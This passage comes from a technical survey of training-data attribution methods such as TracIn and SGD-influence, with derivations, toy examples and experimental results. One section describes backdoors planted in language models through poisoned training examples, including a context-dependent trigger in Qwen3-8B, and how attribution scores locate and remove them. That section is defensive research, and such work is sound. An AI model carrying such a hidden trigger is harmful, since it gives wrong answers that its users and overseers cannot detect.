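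A correction that improves one measure can worsen another. On a small transformer, Nautiyal found that correcting for curvature raised the LDS from about 0.59 to 0.64, while a similar correction made wrong-label detection slightly worse in the table above. The models and corrections were not identical, so this is only suggestive. The score of 0.59 for plain dot products is evidence in their favour, since the LDS tests them against real retraining. But on a 160-million-parameter model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, no method scored above about 0.07, and Nautiyal could not distinguish the methods' performance.

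Wrong-label tests can be partly defended. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) measured examples' effects directly, by training a finished model further with and without each one. These measured effects also helped to identify flipped labels, and on one dataset they separated flipped from correct labels almost perfectly. An accurate score should therefore do reasonably well at finding wrong labels, although an inaccurate score can do so too.

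Removing wrong labels from a dataset does not always make the retrained model more accurate. Vitel and Chhabra removed the worst-scoring 30% of examples from noisy training sets, retrained language models and compared the share of wrong labels removed with the resulting accuracy. With ordinary averaged scores, the correlations between these two measures were mostly 0.4 to 0.7. On Llama-3.2 1B, no influence method led to higher accuracy than removing examples at random, even when it had removed a large fraction of the wrong labels.

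### Large gradients and the examples they hide

TracIn's sensitivity to gradient length helps it find wrong labels but can distort its ordinary rankings. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) built a case where it was clear which training examples were responsible for a prediction. They took 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of frogs and airplanes and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros classified MNIST digits almost at random, while networks trained with them classified every test zero as an airplane.

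Yet neither TracIn nor its rivals consistently put the zeros among the five most influential examples for a test zero. TracInCP came closest. The chain rule shows why the scores missed them. Writing $a$ for the model's output, the gradient of an example is a product of two factors:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a} \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}$$

In a two-class problem with the standard logistic loss, the size of the left-hand factor is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. It is 0.5 for an example the model is unsure of and 0.001 for one it gets right with 99.9% confidence, so the second example's score is 500 times smaller, all else being equal. The zeros were easy to learn and the model learned the same thing from each, so their losses soon fell far below those of the photographs. Each zero therefore had a tiny gradient for most of the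 run, even though the zeros as a group determined the prediction.

The remedy is to divide every gradient by its length, as Liu and Pruthi did to group similar images:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \frac{\nabla \ell(\theta_{t_i}, z) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_{t_i}, q)}{\|\nabla \ell(\theta_{t_i}, z)\|\; \|\nabla \ell(\theta_{t_i}, q)\|}$$

After this change, the top five were consistently zeros, and average precision rose 25-fold for one method. Hammoudeh and Lowd then tested the idea on ordinary data. For a chosen CIFAR-10 image, they deleted the top-ranked training examples, trained 20 new models and counted how many misclassified it. Averaged over five pairs of classes, the normalised scores did as well as the originals or better for every fraction of examples deleted.

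In this experiment, TracInCP found the zeros much more reliably than step-by-step TracIn, although it is the cruder approximation. The zeros' typical loss varied by seven orders of magnitude within the third epoch alone, so step-by-step TracIn gave similar zeros very different scores depending on when each one's batch came up. This complicates the earlier comparison of checkpoints, because closer agreement with the full sum doesn't always help find the examples responsible.

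However, as Hammoudeh and Lowd stress, a long gradient moves the model further, and normalised scores ignore this. Normalised scores are also useless for finding wrong labels by self-influence because, as *dattri* points out, the cosine of a gradient with itself is always 1.

Gradient size has also been a problem for later methods. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) notes that LESS, a version of TracIn for choosing instruction-tuning data, uses cosine similarity to keep an answer's length from affecting its score through gradient size. In reinforcement learning, *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) found that planted bad data can make a training step's gradient larger, so a score may pick out the right step only because its gradient is large.

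### Testing the choice of layer

Gradient length is also very uneven across a network. In one of Hammoudeh and Lowd's image classifiers, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length. They therefore suggest normalising each layer's gradient separately, and this version did best in most of their removal tests.

Yeh and colleagues used deletion tests to compare layers in language models. They prefer these to wrong-label tests because deletion corresponds more directly to influence. For each query, they removed the top proponents, retrained the model several times and measured the change in its score for the query's correct class. Removing proponents should lower that score. They did the same with the top opponents, whose removal should raise the score. The table compares TracIn on the last layer and on the first, the word-embedding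 layer. The embedding version keeps only the ten largest word gradients in each text.

| Task | Layer | Change after removing proponents | Change after removing opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Last | −0.013 | +0.023 |
| Toxic comments | Word embedding | −0.099 | +0.151 |
| News topics | Last | −0.021 | +0.028 |
| News topics | Word embedding | −0.174 | +0.131 |
| Sentence pairs (does one imply the other?) | Last | +0.006 | +0.026 |
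| Sentence pairs (does one imply the other?) | Word embedding | −0.198 | +0.169 |

Removing the examples that last-layer TracIn identified as proponents barely changed the predictions, and for the sentence pairs the small change was in the wrong direction. This matters for the original TracIn paper because its CIFAR-10, encyclopedia and ImageNet experiments all used the last layer. Yeh and colleagues also found that, in their small news classifier, leaving out just the 102 bias parameters nearly doubled the effect of removing proponents, from −0.036 to −0.065.

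To check whether the embedding version of TracIn merely finds texts that share words with the query, Yeh and colleagues compared it with a baseline that multiplies word overlap by the similarity of the loss gradients at the model's output. The baseline beat last-layer TracIn on comments and news, so word overlap explains some of the embedding version's gain, but the embedding version beat the baseline on all three tasks.

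The last layer may do poorly partly because of how people combine scores. When Vitel and Chhabra averaged TracIn scores over many validation examples to filter data for Mistral 7B, the last layer came 12th in their ranking of methods and layers. It rose to joint first when they instead gave each validation example a fixed number of votes for the training examples with its lowest scores, so that no example could dominate through large numbers.

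The best layer may also depend on what one wants to explain. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, fine-tuned an image generator and attributed its pictures using one group of parameters at a time. Some groups were much better than others at finding the training images behind a picture's style, and other groups were better for its subject or background.

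### Planted backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker teaches a model through a few poisoned training examples, such as giving a wrong answer whenever a certain phrase appears. The experimenter knows which examples are poisoned, so backdoors allow a test that compares training examples with a separate query. Nautiyal found that representation similarity, which compares the model's internal activations for two inputs, beat every gradient method on this test. The trigger is so conspicuous that inputs containing it produce similar activations. Nautiyal withheld the exact figures because the run had failed one of its own checks, so this result deserves less weight than the one on wrong labels.

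Li, Zhao and colleagues got the opposite result with a harder backdoor. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on science questions with a trigger that caused wrong answers only in certain contexts. Other training examples paired the same trigger with correct answers in harmless contexts, so spotting the trigger was not enough to identify the backdoor examples. TracIn reached an average precision of 0.872, against 0.492 for representation similarity, 0.115 for gradient length and 0.105 for a random order. Removing the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked highest and retraining cut the attack's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%, with little loss of accuracy on clean questions.

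TracIn's precision of 0.872 came from using the logit of the answer the attacker wanted as the query. Precision fell to 0.481 when the query was the loss averaged over the whole response, which included an explanation. The result also depended on using gradients from several checkpoints, since a plain dot product of gradients at the final model reached only 0.221 even with the logit.

The same team found a similar dependence when searching for wrong labels on CIFAR-10. They ranked training images by how much each one harmed predictions on 5,000 images with trusted labels, rather than by self-influence, so gradient length alone could not determine the ranking. With 20% of the labels wrong, mislabelled images made up 54% of the top tenth of TracIn's ranking when the query was the trusted images' loss and 83% when it was their logits. Removing that tenth and retraining raised test accuracy by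 1.06 points with the loss and 3.20 with the logits.

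## What happens to an example's effect after the step that used it?

TracIn measures an example's effect only during the steps that used it. Training then continues from the parameters those steps produced, so later steps can cancel the effect, move it into other parameters or make it many times larger. In 2019, a year before TracIn appeared, Hara and colleagues worked out how to follow the effect to the end of training.

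### Following a change to the end of the run

A TSLOO compares the real run, with parameters $\theta_t$, with a counterfactual run $\theta'_t$ that leaves $z$ out of step $s$ only. Let $\delta_t = \theta'_t - \theta_t$ be the difference between them. At step $s$ only the real run moves against the gradient of $z$, so just after that step the difference is

$$\delta_{s+1} = \frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\, \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z)$$

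Write $L_t$ for the average loss on batch $B_t$. At each later step, subtracting the real update from the counterfactual one gives

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t - \eta_t \big[\nabla L_t(\theta_t + \delta_t) - \nabla L_t(\theta_t)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in the gradient when the parameters shift by $\delta_t$. For a small shift, this is about $H_t \delta_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of $L_t$ at $\theta_t$. So

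$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta_t H_t)\, \delta_t$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. Every later step multiplies the difference by a matrix of this kind. Multiplying them all together gives the propagation product:

$$P_s = (I - \eta_{T-1} H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{s+2} H_{s+2})(I - \eta_{s+1} H_{s+1})$$

The final difference in parameters is then approximately

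$$\delta_T \approx \frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\, P_s\, \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z)$$

Hara and colleagues gave the name SGD-influence to the true difference between the two runs, and later papers also use it for this estimate. If an example appears in several epochs, the estimate adds one such term for each appearance. Taking the dot product with the query's gradient at the final model turns the difference in parameters into a difference in query loss:

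$$\mathrm{TSLOO}_s(z, q) \approx \frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\, \nabla \ell(\theta_T, q)^{\top} P_s\, \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z)$$

Wang and colleagues reach the same formula by giving $z$ a weight of $1 - \varepsilon$ at step $s$, so $\varepsilon = 0$ is the real run and $\varepsilon = 1$ is the counterfactual run, which skips $z$ at that step. They differentiate the final parameters with respect to $\varepsilon$ through all the later steps, which is called unrolling, and use the slope at $\varepsilon = 0$ to predict the final parameters at $\varepsilon = 1$.

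The derivation holds even if the loss has more than one minimum or training has not converged, but it requires the two runs to stay close enough for the Hessian to describe how their gradients differ. Deng and colleagues find that the estimate gets worse with larger learning rates and more remaining steps.

### TracIn's formula for the same step

TracIn's score for the same use of $z$ is

$$\frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\, \nabla \ell(\theta_s, q)^{\top}\, \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z)$$

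This formula has no propagation product, which amounts to setting every later Hessian to zero. It also takes the query's gradient at step $s$, while the unrolled formula takes it at the end of training.

Both differences arise because the two formulas use the query loss at different times. By the chain rule, the vector $P_s^{\top} \nabla \ell(\theta_T, q)$ is the gradient of the *final* query loss with respect to the parameters just after step $s$, whereas TracIn uses the gradient of the *current* query loss. At the last step of training, there are no later updates to propagate through, so the two formulas almost agree.

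Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, describe TracIn as resting on a hidden additive assumption. TracIn sums its terms, so their order makes no difference. In their example, the training loss changes at just one step. TracIn then estimates the change in the final parameters with a single term, although changing the loss at that step also alters every later step. For each later step, their corrected formula adds a term that multiplies the learning rate, the Hessian and the parameter change built up so far. Unrolling that formula gives the propagation product.

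### Fading

The four-step run shows how much the missing product can matter. Its loss has a second derivative of 1 and its learning rate is 0.5, so every later step multiplies a difference in the parameter by $1 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$.

Dropping step 1 leaves $\theta$ at 0 instead of 0.5, a difference of −0.5. The three remaining steps each halve this difference, to −0.25, −0.125 and then −0.0625, so the run ends at 0.875 instead of 0.9375. The final loss is 0.0078 instead of 0.0020, a rise of 0.0059. TracIn's idealised score for step 1 is 0.375, which is 64 times this rise.

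| Step dropped | Difference in $\theta$ just after the step | Factor from later steps | Difference in final $\theta$ | Idealised TracIn score | Actual rise in final loss | Unrolled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.125 | −0.0625 | 0.375 | 0.0059 | 0.0039 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.0625 | 0.0938 | 0.0059 | 0.0039 |
| 3 | −0.125 | 0.5 | −0.0625 | 0.0234 | 0.0059 | 0.0039 |
| 4 | −0.0625 | 1 | −0.0625 | 0.0059 | 0.0059 | 0.0039 |

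In this run, dropping a step has the same effect on the final model whichever step is dropped. Early steps move $\theta$ further, but more steps follow to make up for a dropped one, and these two effects cancel exactly. The idealised TracIn score matches the true effect only for step 4, which has no steps after it.

The unrolled estimate correctly ranks the steps as equal but underestimates their effects by a third. It predicts the difference in $\theta$ exactly, because the second derivative is constant. The error comes from converting that difference into a change in loss. The estimate uses the query's slope at the final model, which has magnitude 0.0625, but the slope steepens to 0.125 where the counterfactual run ends.

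In a larger model, an effect fades at different speeds in different directions. With learning rate $\eta$, each step multiplies a parameter difference in a direction of curvature $\sigma$ by $1 - \eta\sigma$, so $K$ steps multiply it by about $e^{-\eta K \sigma}$. At a learning rate of 0.1, 100 steps shrink the difference to about 0.003% of its size if the curvature is 1, but leave about 90% of it if the curvature is 0.01. Bae and colleagues describe training as forgetting what happened in high-curvature directions and retaining it in low-curvature ones.

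Wang and colleagues connect fading to the content of the later data. They approximate each Hessian using the gradients of the examples in its batch. Under this approximation, the long-run effect of $z$ is its immediate push on the parameters minus a multiple of the long-run effect of each later example. The multiple is larger when the later example's gradient points the same way as that of $z$. So a document on quantum computing loses more of its influence when many similar documents follow than when few do. This loss doesn't mean the model has forgotten the subject, because the later documents teach the same thing.

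Fading also explains where the influence function's inverse Hessian comes from. Suppose $z$ pushes the parameters by $\eta g$ at every step, in a direction of curvature $\sigma$. The latest push is still at full strength, the one before it has shrunk by a factor of $1 - \eta\sigma$, and so on. If that factor lies between −1 and 1, the total approaches

$$\eta g \big[1 + (1 - \eta\sigma) + (1 - \eta\sigma)^2 + \dots\big] = \frac{g}{\sigma}$$

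Dividing by the curvature in every direction is the same as multiplying by $H^{-1}$. But in a completely flat direction, the pushes never fade, and their sum depends on the path training took. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) proves a version of this for SGD, showing that under certain conditions, when training converges, the unrolled estimate approaches the influence function plus a part in the flat directions.

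### Conversion

An effect can also move from one parameter to another. Suppose a model predicts house prices with two weights, one for floor area and one for the number of rooms. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The query is a house with an unusually large floor area but an average number of rooms, so its gradient involves only the area weight, coordinate 1. The training example $z$ has an average floor area but unusually many rooms, so a step on it moves only the room weight, coordinate 2, by $\delta$.

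TracIn gives $z$ a score of exactly zero, because the two gradients have no coordinate in common. Now let training take one more step, on a batch that reflects the whole dataset. With squared error as the loss, the Hessian is the matrix of the features' variances and correlations, and the shift caused by $z$ becomes

$$\left(I - 0.5 \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{bmatrix}\right) \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ \delta \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & -0.4 \\ -0.4 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ \delta \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} -0.4\,\delta \\ 0.5\,\delta \end{bmatrix}$$

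The area weight has moved by $-0.4\delta$, which changes the query's predicted price. If $\delta$ is positive, $z$ raised the model's predicted prices for houses with many rooms. Those houses tend to be large, so the next step corrects their predictions partly by lowering the area weight. Whether this improves the query's prediction depends on whether that prediction was too high or too low, but the effect is not zero in either case.

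The shift in the area weight stays at $-0.4\delta$ after a second step and is still $-0.17\delta$ after ten. It fades slowly because part of it lies in a direction with a curvature of only 0.2, in which one weight rises as the other falls.

This loss is an ordinary smooth bowl with a single minimum, and the only requirement is that its Hessian has nonzero off-diagonal entries. When a network's parameters work together to produce an output, the Hessian of its loss generally has many such entries.

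### Growth

Where the loss curves downward, later steps increase the difference between two runs that start slightly apart, because the slope gets steeper with distance from the top of the ridge. With a curvature of −0.2 and a learning rate of 0.5, each step multiplies the difference by $1 - 0.5 \times (-0.2) = 1.1$, so 50 steps multiply it by $1.1^{50}$, or about 117. If dropping $z$ moves a parameter by 0.001, the final difference is about 0.117. For a query whose loss rises in proportion to that parameter, TracIn's score would be too small by the same factor.

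Very steep upward curvature can also make the difference grow. If the learning rate times the curvature is more than 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a curvature of 5, each step multiplies the difference by 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −1.5, so it changes sign and grows by half every time.

In experiments with ResNet on CIFAR-10, Schioppa and colleagues found that the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the curvature in the most downward-curving direction, was about −5. If the curvature stayed at −5, a learning rate of 0.01 would multiply a difference in that direction by 1.05 per step, and by about 130 over 100 steps. In practice the curvature changes as the model's parameters change, so the difference is unlikely to keep growing at a steady rate.

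They also measured how fast real runs separate. Starting from a checkpoint partway through training, they continued the run twice with the same batches and random numbers, once as normal and once with extra weight on 16 training examples. They did this with ResNet and with BERT, a language model they were training to classify sentences by sentiment. In both cases, the distance between the two runs' parameters grew exponentially with the sum of the learning rates used so far, quickly at first and then more slowly.

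The extra weight pushed the parameters at every step, so the distance between the runs' parameters would have grown somewhat even without amplification. But under TracIn's additive formula, it should grow only in proportion to the number of steps when the learning rate is constant. A large distance doesn't necessarily mean a large change for a given query, since the runs may separate mainly in directions that hardly affect it.

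### How the total can be right and the shares misleading

In all three cases, TracIn's idealised scores still add up to the total fall in query loss. The individual shares are misleading despite the correct total because removing an example also changes the effect of later steps on that loss.

For a run with one example per step, let $f_t$ be the fall in query loss at step $t$, and let $f'_t$ be the fall at the same step when $z$ is missing from step $s$. The effect of removing $z$ is then exactly

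$$\mathrm{TSLOO}_s(z, q) = f_s - \sum_{t > s} \big(f'_t - f_t\big)$$

TracIn's idealised score is $f_s$ alone. The sum measures how much more, or less, the later steps reduce the loss when $z$ is absent.

In the four-step run, step 1 lowers the loss by 0.375, and the next three steps lower it by another 0.123 in total. Without step 1, those three steps start from a higher loss and lower it by 0.492. They make up 0.369 of the missing 0.375, so step 1's true effect on the final loss is 0.0059.

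In conversion, by contrast, an example's own step doesn't change the query loss but causes the next step to do so. TracIn credits that change to the examples in the next batch, because it happened during their step. The total is still correct, since the change is counted once, but the example that caused it gets no credit. When a difference grows along a ridge, TracIn likewise assigns nearly all of the growth to the examples used later.

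Leave-one-out effects do not add up to the total fall in loss either. In the four-step run, the effect is 0.0059 for each step and 0.023 in all, but the loss fell by 0.498.

TracIn's total is therefore a reliable measure of how much the loss fell during a run, and its scores for each step are also reliable if the steps are small. The same scores can be wrong by any factor, or have the wrong sign, when used to predict how removing an example would change the finished model. *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022) describes TracIn as assigning contributions for "actual work done during the training process". Whether the effect of removal is the better standard for measuring contributions is a separate question.

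### Working backward through the run

Carrying each example's effect forward would take a separate vector, as long as the list of parameters, for every training example. Hara and colleagues avoid this by starting at the end of the run and carrying a single vector backward. The method needs the same records of the run as step-by-step TracIn. The scores for a chosen query then take four instructions:

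1. Set $u$ to the query's gradient at the final model, and set every example's score to zero.
2. Load the last step $t$. For each example $z$ in its batch, add $\frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\, u \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$ to the score of $z$.
3. Replace $u$ with $u - \eta_t H_t u$.
4. Go back one step and repeat instructions 2 and 3 until the start of the run.

The dot product in instruction 2 is the same as TracIn's, except that $u$ replaces the query's gradient at that step. At each stage of training, $u$ approximates how a small change to the current parameters would affect the final query loss.

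On the four-step run, $u$ starts at −0.0625. Each step back halves it, while the training example's gradient doubles, from −0.125 at step 4 to −1 at step 1. Their product stays the same, so every step gets a score of 0.0039, as in the table.

The program computes $H_t u$ without writing out the Hessian by taking the dot product of $u$ with the batch's gradient, then differentiating the result with respect to the parameters while holding $u$ fixed. One backward pass gives scores for all the training examples, but each new query needs another pass. Storing the records limits the method to small models. As of 2024, Bae and colleagues knew of no one who had applied exact unrolling to a model larger than one of Hara and colleagues' own, which had about 300,000 parameters.

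In the TracIn paper, Pruthi and colleagues call this algorithm closely related to their own method. They say it measures an example's influence on the overall loss, whereas TracIn explains the loss on a single query. But Hara and colleagues point out that the starting vector $u$ can be the gradient of any single query. Pruthi and colleagues also consider the Hessian calculation less relevant to their problem, because idealised TracIn requires the query to be known before training, but the backward algorithm needs the query only after the run has finished.

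### Tests against real counterfactual runs

Hara and colleagues checked their estimates against actual training reruns on census records, newsgroup posts about two kinds of computer hardware, and handwritten ones and sevens from MNIST. They drew 200 training examples and 200 validation examples from each source, trained logistic regression and a neural network with two layers of eight units, and used the average validation loss as the query. They repeated the experiment 100 times with different random samples.

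The table gives the average Kendall's tau between the estimated and true effects. A tau of 0.45 means the estimates put about 72% of pairs of examples in the right order, compared with 50% for a random ranking.

| Data | Model | SGD-influence | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | Logistic regression | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Newsgroup posts | Logistic regression | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| MNIST ones and sevens | Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.70 |
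| Census records | Neural network | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Newsgroup posts | Neural network | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| MNIST ones and sevens | Neural network | 0.45 | 0.27 |

SGD-influence did better than the influence function in every case, even on logistic regression, the setting that best suits the influence function. Hara and colleagues attribute some of the influence function's errors to very small eigenvalues in the Hessian, which make its inverse numerically unstable. For the neural networks, they had to add a constant to the Hessian's diagonal to make the formula usable.

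The results for neural networks are much weaker than those for logistic regression, even though the networks trained for only 100 steps. Hara and colleagues also compared the 20 examples with the most extreme true effects, ten in each direction, with the 20 that each method selected. For the network trained on newsgroup posts, SGD-influence found only about eight of the 20.

The test is also somewhat easier than it looks, because the "true" effect was the real difference in parameters multiplied by the validation loss's gradient at the final model, not the measured change in validation loss. This tests the propagation product directly but leaves out the error from treating that loss as linear. In the four-step run, an estimate of 0.0039 would count as perfect by this standard, although the loss actually rises by 0.0059.

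In a larger experiment, Hara and colleagues tested whether the scores could be used to improve a model. They trained convolutional networks for 20 epochs on 50,000 MNIST images and on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, and held back 10,000 images from each dataset for validation. They then removed the training images with the most harmful estimated effects on validation loss, retrained, and measured the error on separate test images, repeating the procedure across 30 splits of the data. With 100 images removed, the test error fell in 25 of the 30 MNIST runs and 26 of the 30 CIFAR-10 runs.

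Removing images at random gave no statistically significant improvement, nor did removing those picked by two outlier-detection methods. Removing images chosen by influence functions gave significant improvements, but smaller ones than SGD-influence gave. One of the outlier detectors tended to choose images with noisy or vivid backgrounds, which look strange but apparently did little harm. SGD-influence chose less conspicuous images with confusing shapes or backgrounds.

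A version that went back through only the last epoch needed less computation and worked about as well. This is not very surprising, because in the main experiment the retrained networks used the full dataset for 19 epochs and left out the harmful images only in the last one, so the experiment was mostly a test of effects within a single epoch. Hara and colleagues also removed the images from all 20 epochs and report that the error fell in that case too.

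The experiments did not compare against TracIn, which did not yet exist. They show that a method that follows the training run can beat a formula based only on the final model. TracIn also follows the run, so the experiments don't show how much the propagation product improves on TracIn.

### How much the product changes a ranking

Some evidence suggests that the Hessian matters less in practice than the numerical cases imply. *HYDRA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) estimates the same long-run effects but sets the Hessian of the data loss to zero to save computation. It is halfway between TracIn and SGD-influence, because it takes the query's gradient at the final model but does not propagate an example's effect through the later batches. It does keep the effect of weight decay, the common practice of shrinking all parameters slightly at every step.

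One experiment tracked the effects of 500 training images, with and without the Hessian, on a network of about 62,000 parameters trained for 200 epochs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. From the 100th epoch on, the two sets of scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.986 and disagreed about whether an image helped or hurt in only 1.4% of cases. Influence functions had a correlation of 0.820 with the scores computed with the Hessian, and gave the wrong sign 13% of the time.

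In that experiment, leaving out the Hessian barely changed the ranking. However, the ranking was compared with the full unrolled estimate, not with retraining, so a high correlation shows only that the two estimates agree. Bae and colleagues, who judge methods by how well they predict the results of retraining, also tried HYDRA on Fashion-MNIST and concluded that approximating the Hessian accurately is important for good performance.

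The number of epochs may also have helped the simpler version. Each image appeared 200 times, both early and late in the run, so fading may have shrunk all the images' scores by a similar factor and left their ranking unchanged. If training uses an example only once, its fading isn't averaged over early and late steps, and its score depends entirely on the steps that follow it.

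## Is removing the example the right test?

Pruthi and colleagues reject the effect of removing an example as the right standard for judging TracIn's scores. They argue that if a training set contains copies or near copies of an example, deleting one of them is likely to have no effect, even though the copies together matter. Scoring each copy by the effect of removing it would therefore likely give every copy a score near zero, as if none of them had influenced the model.

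The four identical examples in the four-step run fit this description, since their separate leave-one-out effects add up to less than 5% of the total fall in loss. Deleting several at once gives a different picture:

| Copies deleted | Rise in final loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0059 |
| 2 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 0.123 |
| 4 | 0.498 |

Deleting all four copies shows their combined effect, which is the whole fall. So the duplicates argument is a good reason not to add up leave-one-out effects, but it doesn't make 0.0059 wrong as a prediction of what deleting one copy would do.

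TracIn's idealised scores for the four copies also add up to 0.498, but the total for a smaller group depends on when its copies appear in training. The first two copies score 0.469 together, although deleting both raises the loss by only 0.029. The last two score 0.029 together, which is exactly how much deleting them raises the loss, because no training steps follow them.

### Scores as a record of the run

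*Reciprocity in Machine Learning*, co-written by one of TracIn's inventors, contains a different defence. It compares what people contribute to a model through their data with what they gain from its predictions. On this view, a TracIn score measures what someone's data did in the actual run, not what would have happened without it. The first copy's score of 0.375 is then correct, because the first step lowered the loss by that amount, and its difference from 0.0059 is not an error.

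TracIn's scores can also be far more repeatable than those from removal and retraining. In an experiment with film ratings from 943 people, researchers measured each person's contribution to the model's predictions for other people over ten random splits of the data, then divided the mean by the standard deviation. This ratio was above 76 for 90% of people with TracIn, and below 0.49 for 90% of people with removal and retraining. The experiment used every training rating at every step, so the order of the data could not affect the scores. A repeatable score can still predict the effect of deletion poorly.

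A record of the run also has a weakness, because an example's credit can keep growing after the model has stopped changing. Suppose the query and example A both have the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, while example B has the loss $\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2$. Training starts at $\theta = 0$ and uses both examples in every batch, with a learning rate of 0.5. The two gradients cancel, so $\theta$ never moves and the query loss stays at 0.5. Yet each step adds 0.25 to A's score and subtracts 0.25 from B's, so after 1,000 steps the scores are +250 and −250. Their sum is zero, which correctly matches the unchanged query loss. But removing A would let $\theta$ settle at −1 and raise the query loss by 1.5, however long the run lasted.

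*Reciprocity in Machine Learning* reports something similar in a model that predicts the progress of diabetes. When training continued for 1,000 steps instead of 200, the loss on new patients rose by only about 1%, but the credits kept growing, probably because the individual gradients stayed large although their sum was small.

### Averaging over subsets

The Shapley value offers a way to keep the correct total while treating copies equally. Let $v(S)$ be the fall in query loss from training on the subset $S$ alone. The Shapley value of $z$ in a training set $D$ of $n$ examples is

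$$\phi(z) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{z\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[v(S \cup \{z\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The formula averages what $z$ adds to subsets of each size, then averages those results over the sizes. In the four-step run, where a missing example's step is left empty, a copy adds 0.375 to an empty set, 0.0938 to one other copy, 0.0234 to two and 0.0059 to three. The average is 0.1245 per copy, so the four copies together account for the full 0.498.

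| Measure | First copy | Last copy | Sum over the four copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.0059 | 0.0059 | 0.023 |
| Idealised TracIn | 0.375 | 0.0059 | 0.498 |
| Shapley value | 0.1245 | 0.1245 | 0.498 |

The four numbers averaged to get the Shapley value are the same as TracIn's four idealised scores, so in this run each copy's Shapley value equals the average TracIn score it would have across every possible training order.

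Defenders of the Shapley value usually appeal to its axioms. Wang, Mittal and colleagues explain that it is the only measure with four properties: an example that never adds anything scores zero, interchangeable examples score the same, the scores sum to the total, and scores for separate queries can be added together. But these properties guarantee fairness only after someone has decided what to count. Diehl and Wilson (2025) argue in *The Surprising Amount of Arbitrariness in Shapley-Value Data Valuation* that the results depend on many choices that have little to do with the learning task, and that this threatens the claim to fairness.

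One such choice is whether the members of the team are examples or people. Suppose one person supplied one of the four copies and another supplied the other three. The two people get 0.1245 and 0.374 if each copy counts as a member, but 0.190 and 0.308 if each person does. Both divisions satisfy all four axioms.

Another choice is how to train on a subset. Wang, Mittal and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether to keep the settings chosen for the full dataset or adjust them to the subset's size. If the program in the toy run always took four steps, repeating examples when some were missing, a single copy would be enough to produce the whole fall in loss. Deleting one of the four copies would then have no effect, although each copy's Shapley value would still be 0.1245.

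The main practical obstacle is computation. Four examples have 16 subsets, but 1,000 examples have about $10^{301}$, and each subset requires at least one training run. Sampling subsets reduces the number of runs, but not enough to be feasible for a large model.

### In-Run Data Shapley

In-Run Data Shapley, the method that Wang, Mittal and colleagues use to divide credit within each batch, avoids this retraining. At step $t$, the value of a subset $S$ of the batch is the fall in query loss that the step would have produced if it had used only the gradients in $S$:

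$$v_t(S) = \ell(\theta_t, q) - \ell\Big(\theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|} \sum_{z \in S} \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z),\; q\Big)$$

An example's final score is the sum of its Shapley values over all the steps that used it. Shapley values are additive, so this score is also the example's Shapley value for the sum of all the $v_t$.

The paper interprets that sum as the total change in loss in a counterfactual run that used only the subset. This is misleading because every $v_t$ starts from $\theta_t$, the real run's parameters, which examples outside the subset helped to produce. In the four-step run, the sum for copies 2, 3 and 4 is 0.123, but training on only those three copies lowers the loss by 0.492. In-Run Data Shapley therefore leaves out effects on later steps, just as TracIn does. Elsewhere the paper describes the scores more accurately, as capturing the "immediate effects" of data on each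 update.

With one example per batch, that example gets all the credit for its step, $\ell(\theta_t, q) - \ell(\theta_{t+1}, q)$, which is TracIn's idealised score. The first copy again gets 0.375 and the last 0.0059. The rule that interchangeable examples must score the same still holds, because they are not interchangeable under this definition. The first can act only at step 1, when the model has most to learn, and the last only at step 4. If every batch contained all four copies, each would score 0.1245.

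In tests on GPT-2, the first-order formula predicted these one-step changes in loss with a Spearman correlation above 0.94.

Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, makes it harder to attribute even a single step to particular examples. It moves the parameters along a running average of past gradients. With the usual setting, a new gradient has only 10% of its eventual weight at its own step, and the other 90% is spread over later steps. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, hold the past averages fixed while they calculate each example's share of the current step. Under that convention, their formula had a correlation above 0.99 with the true contributions.

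They also calculated Shapley values by retraining on subsets, once with SGD and once with Adam, and found a correlation of only 0.058 between the two sets of values. Noise in both sets probably lowered the correlation, but the result suggests that an example's value depends partly on the optimizer.

### One run or the average over many

Step-by-step TracIn scores copies differently because it describes one run, whereas TracInCP comes closer to an average over many.

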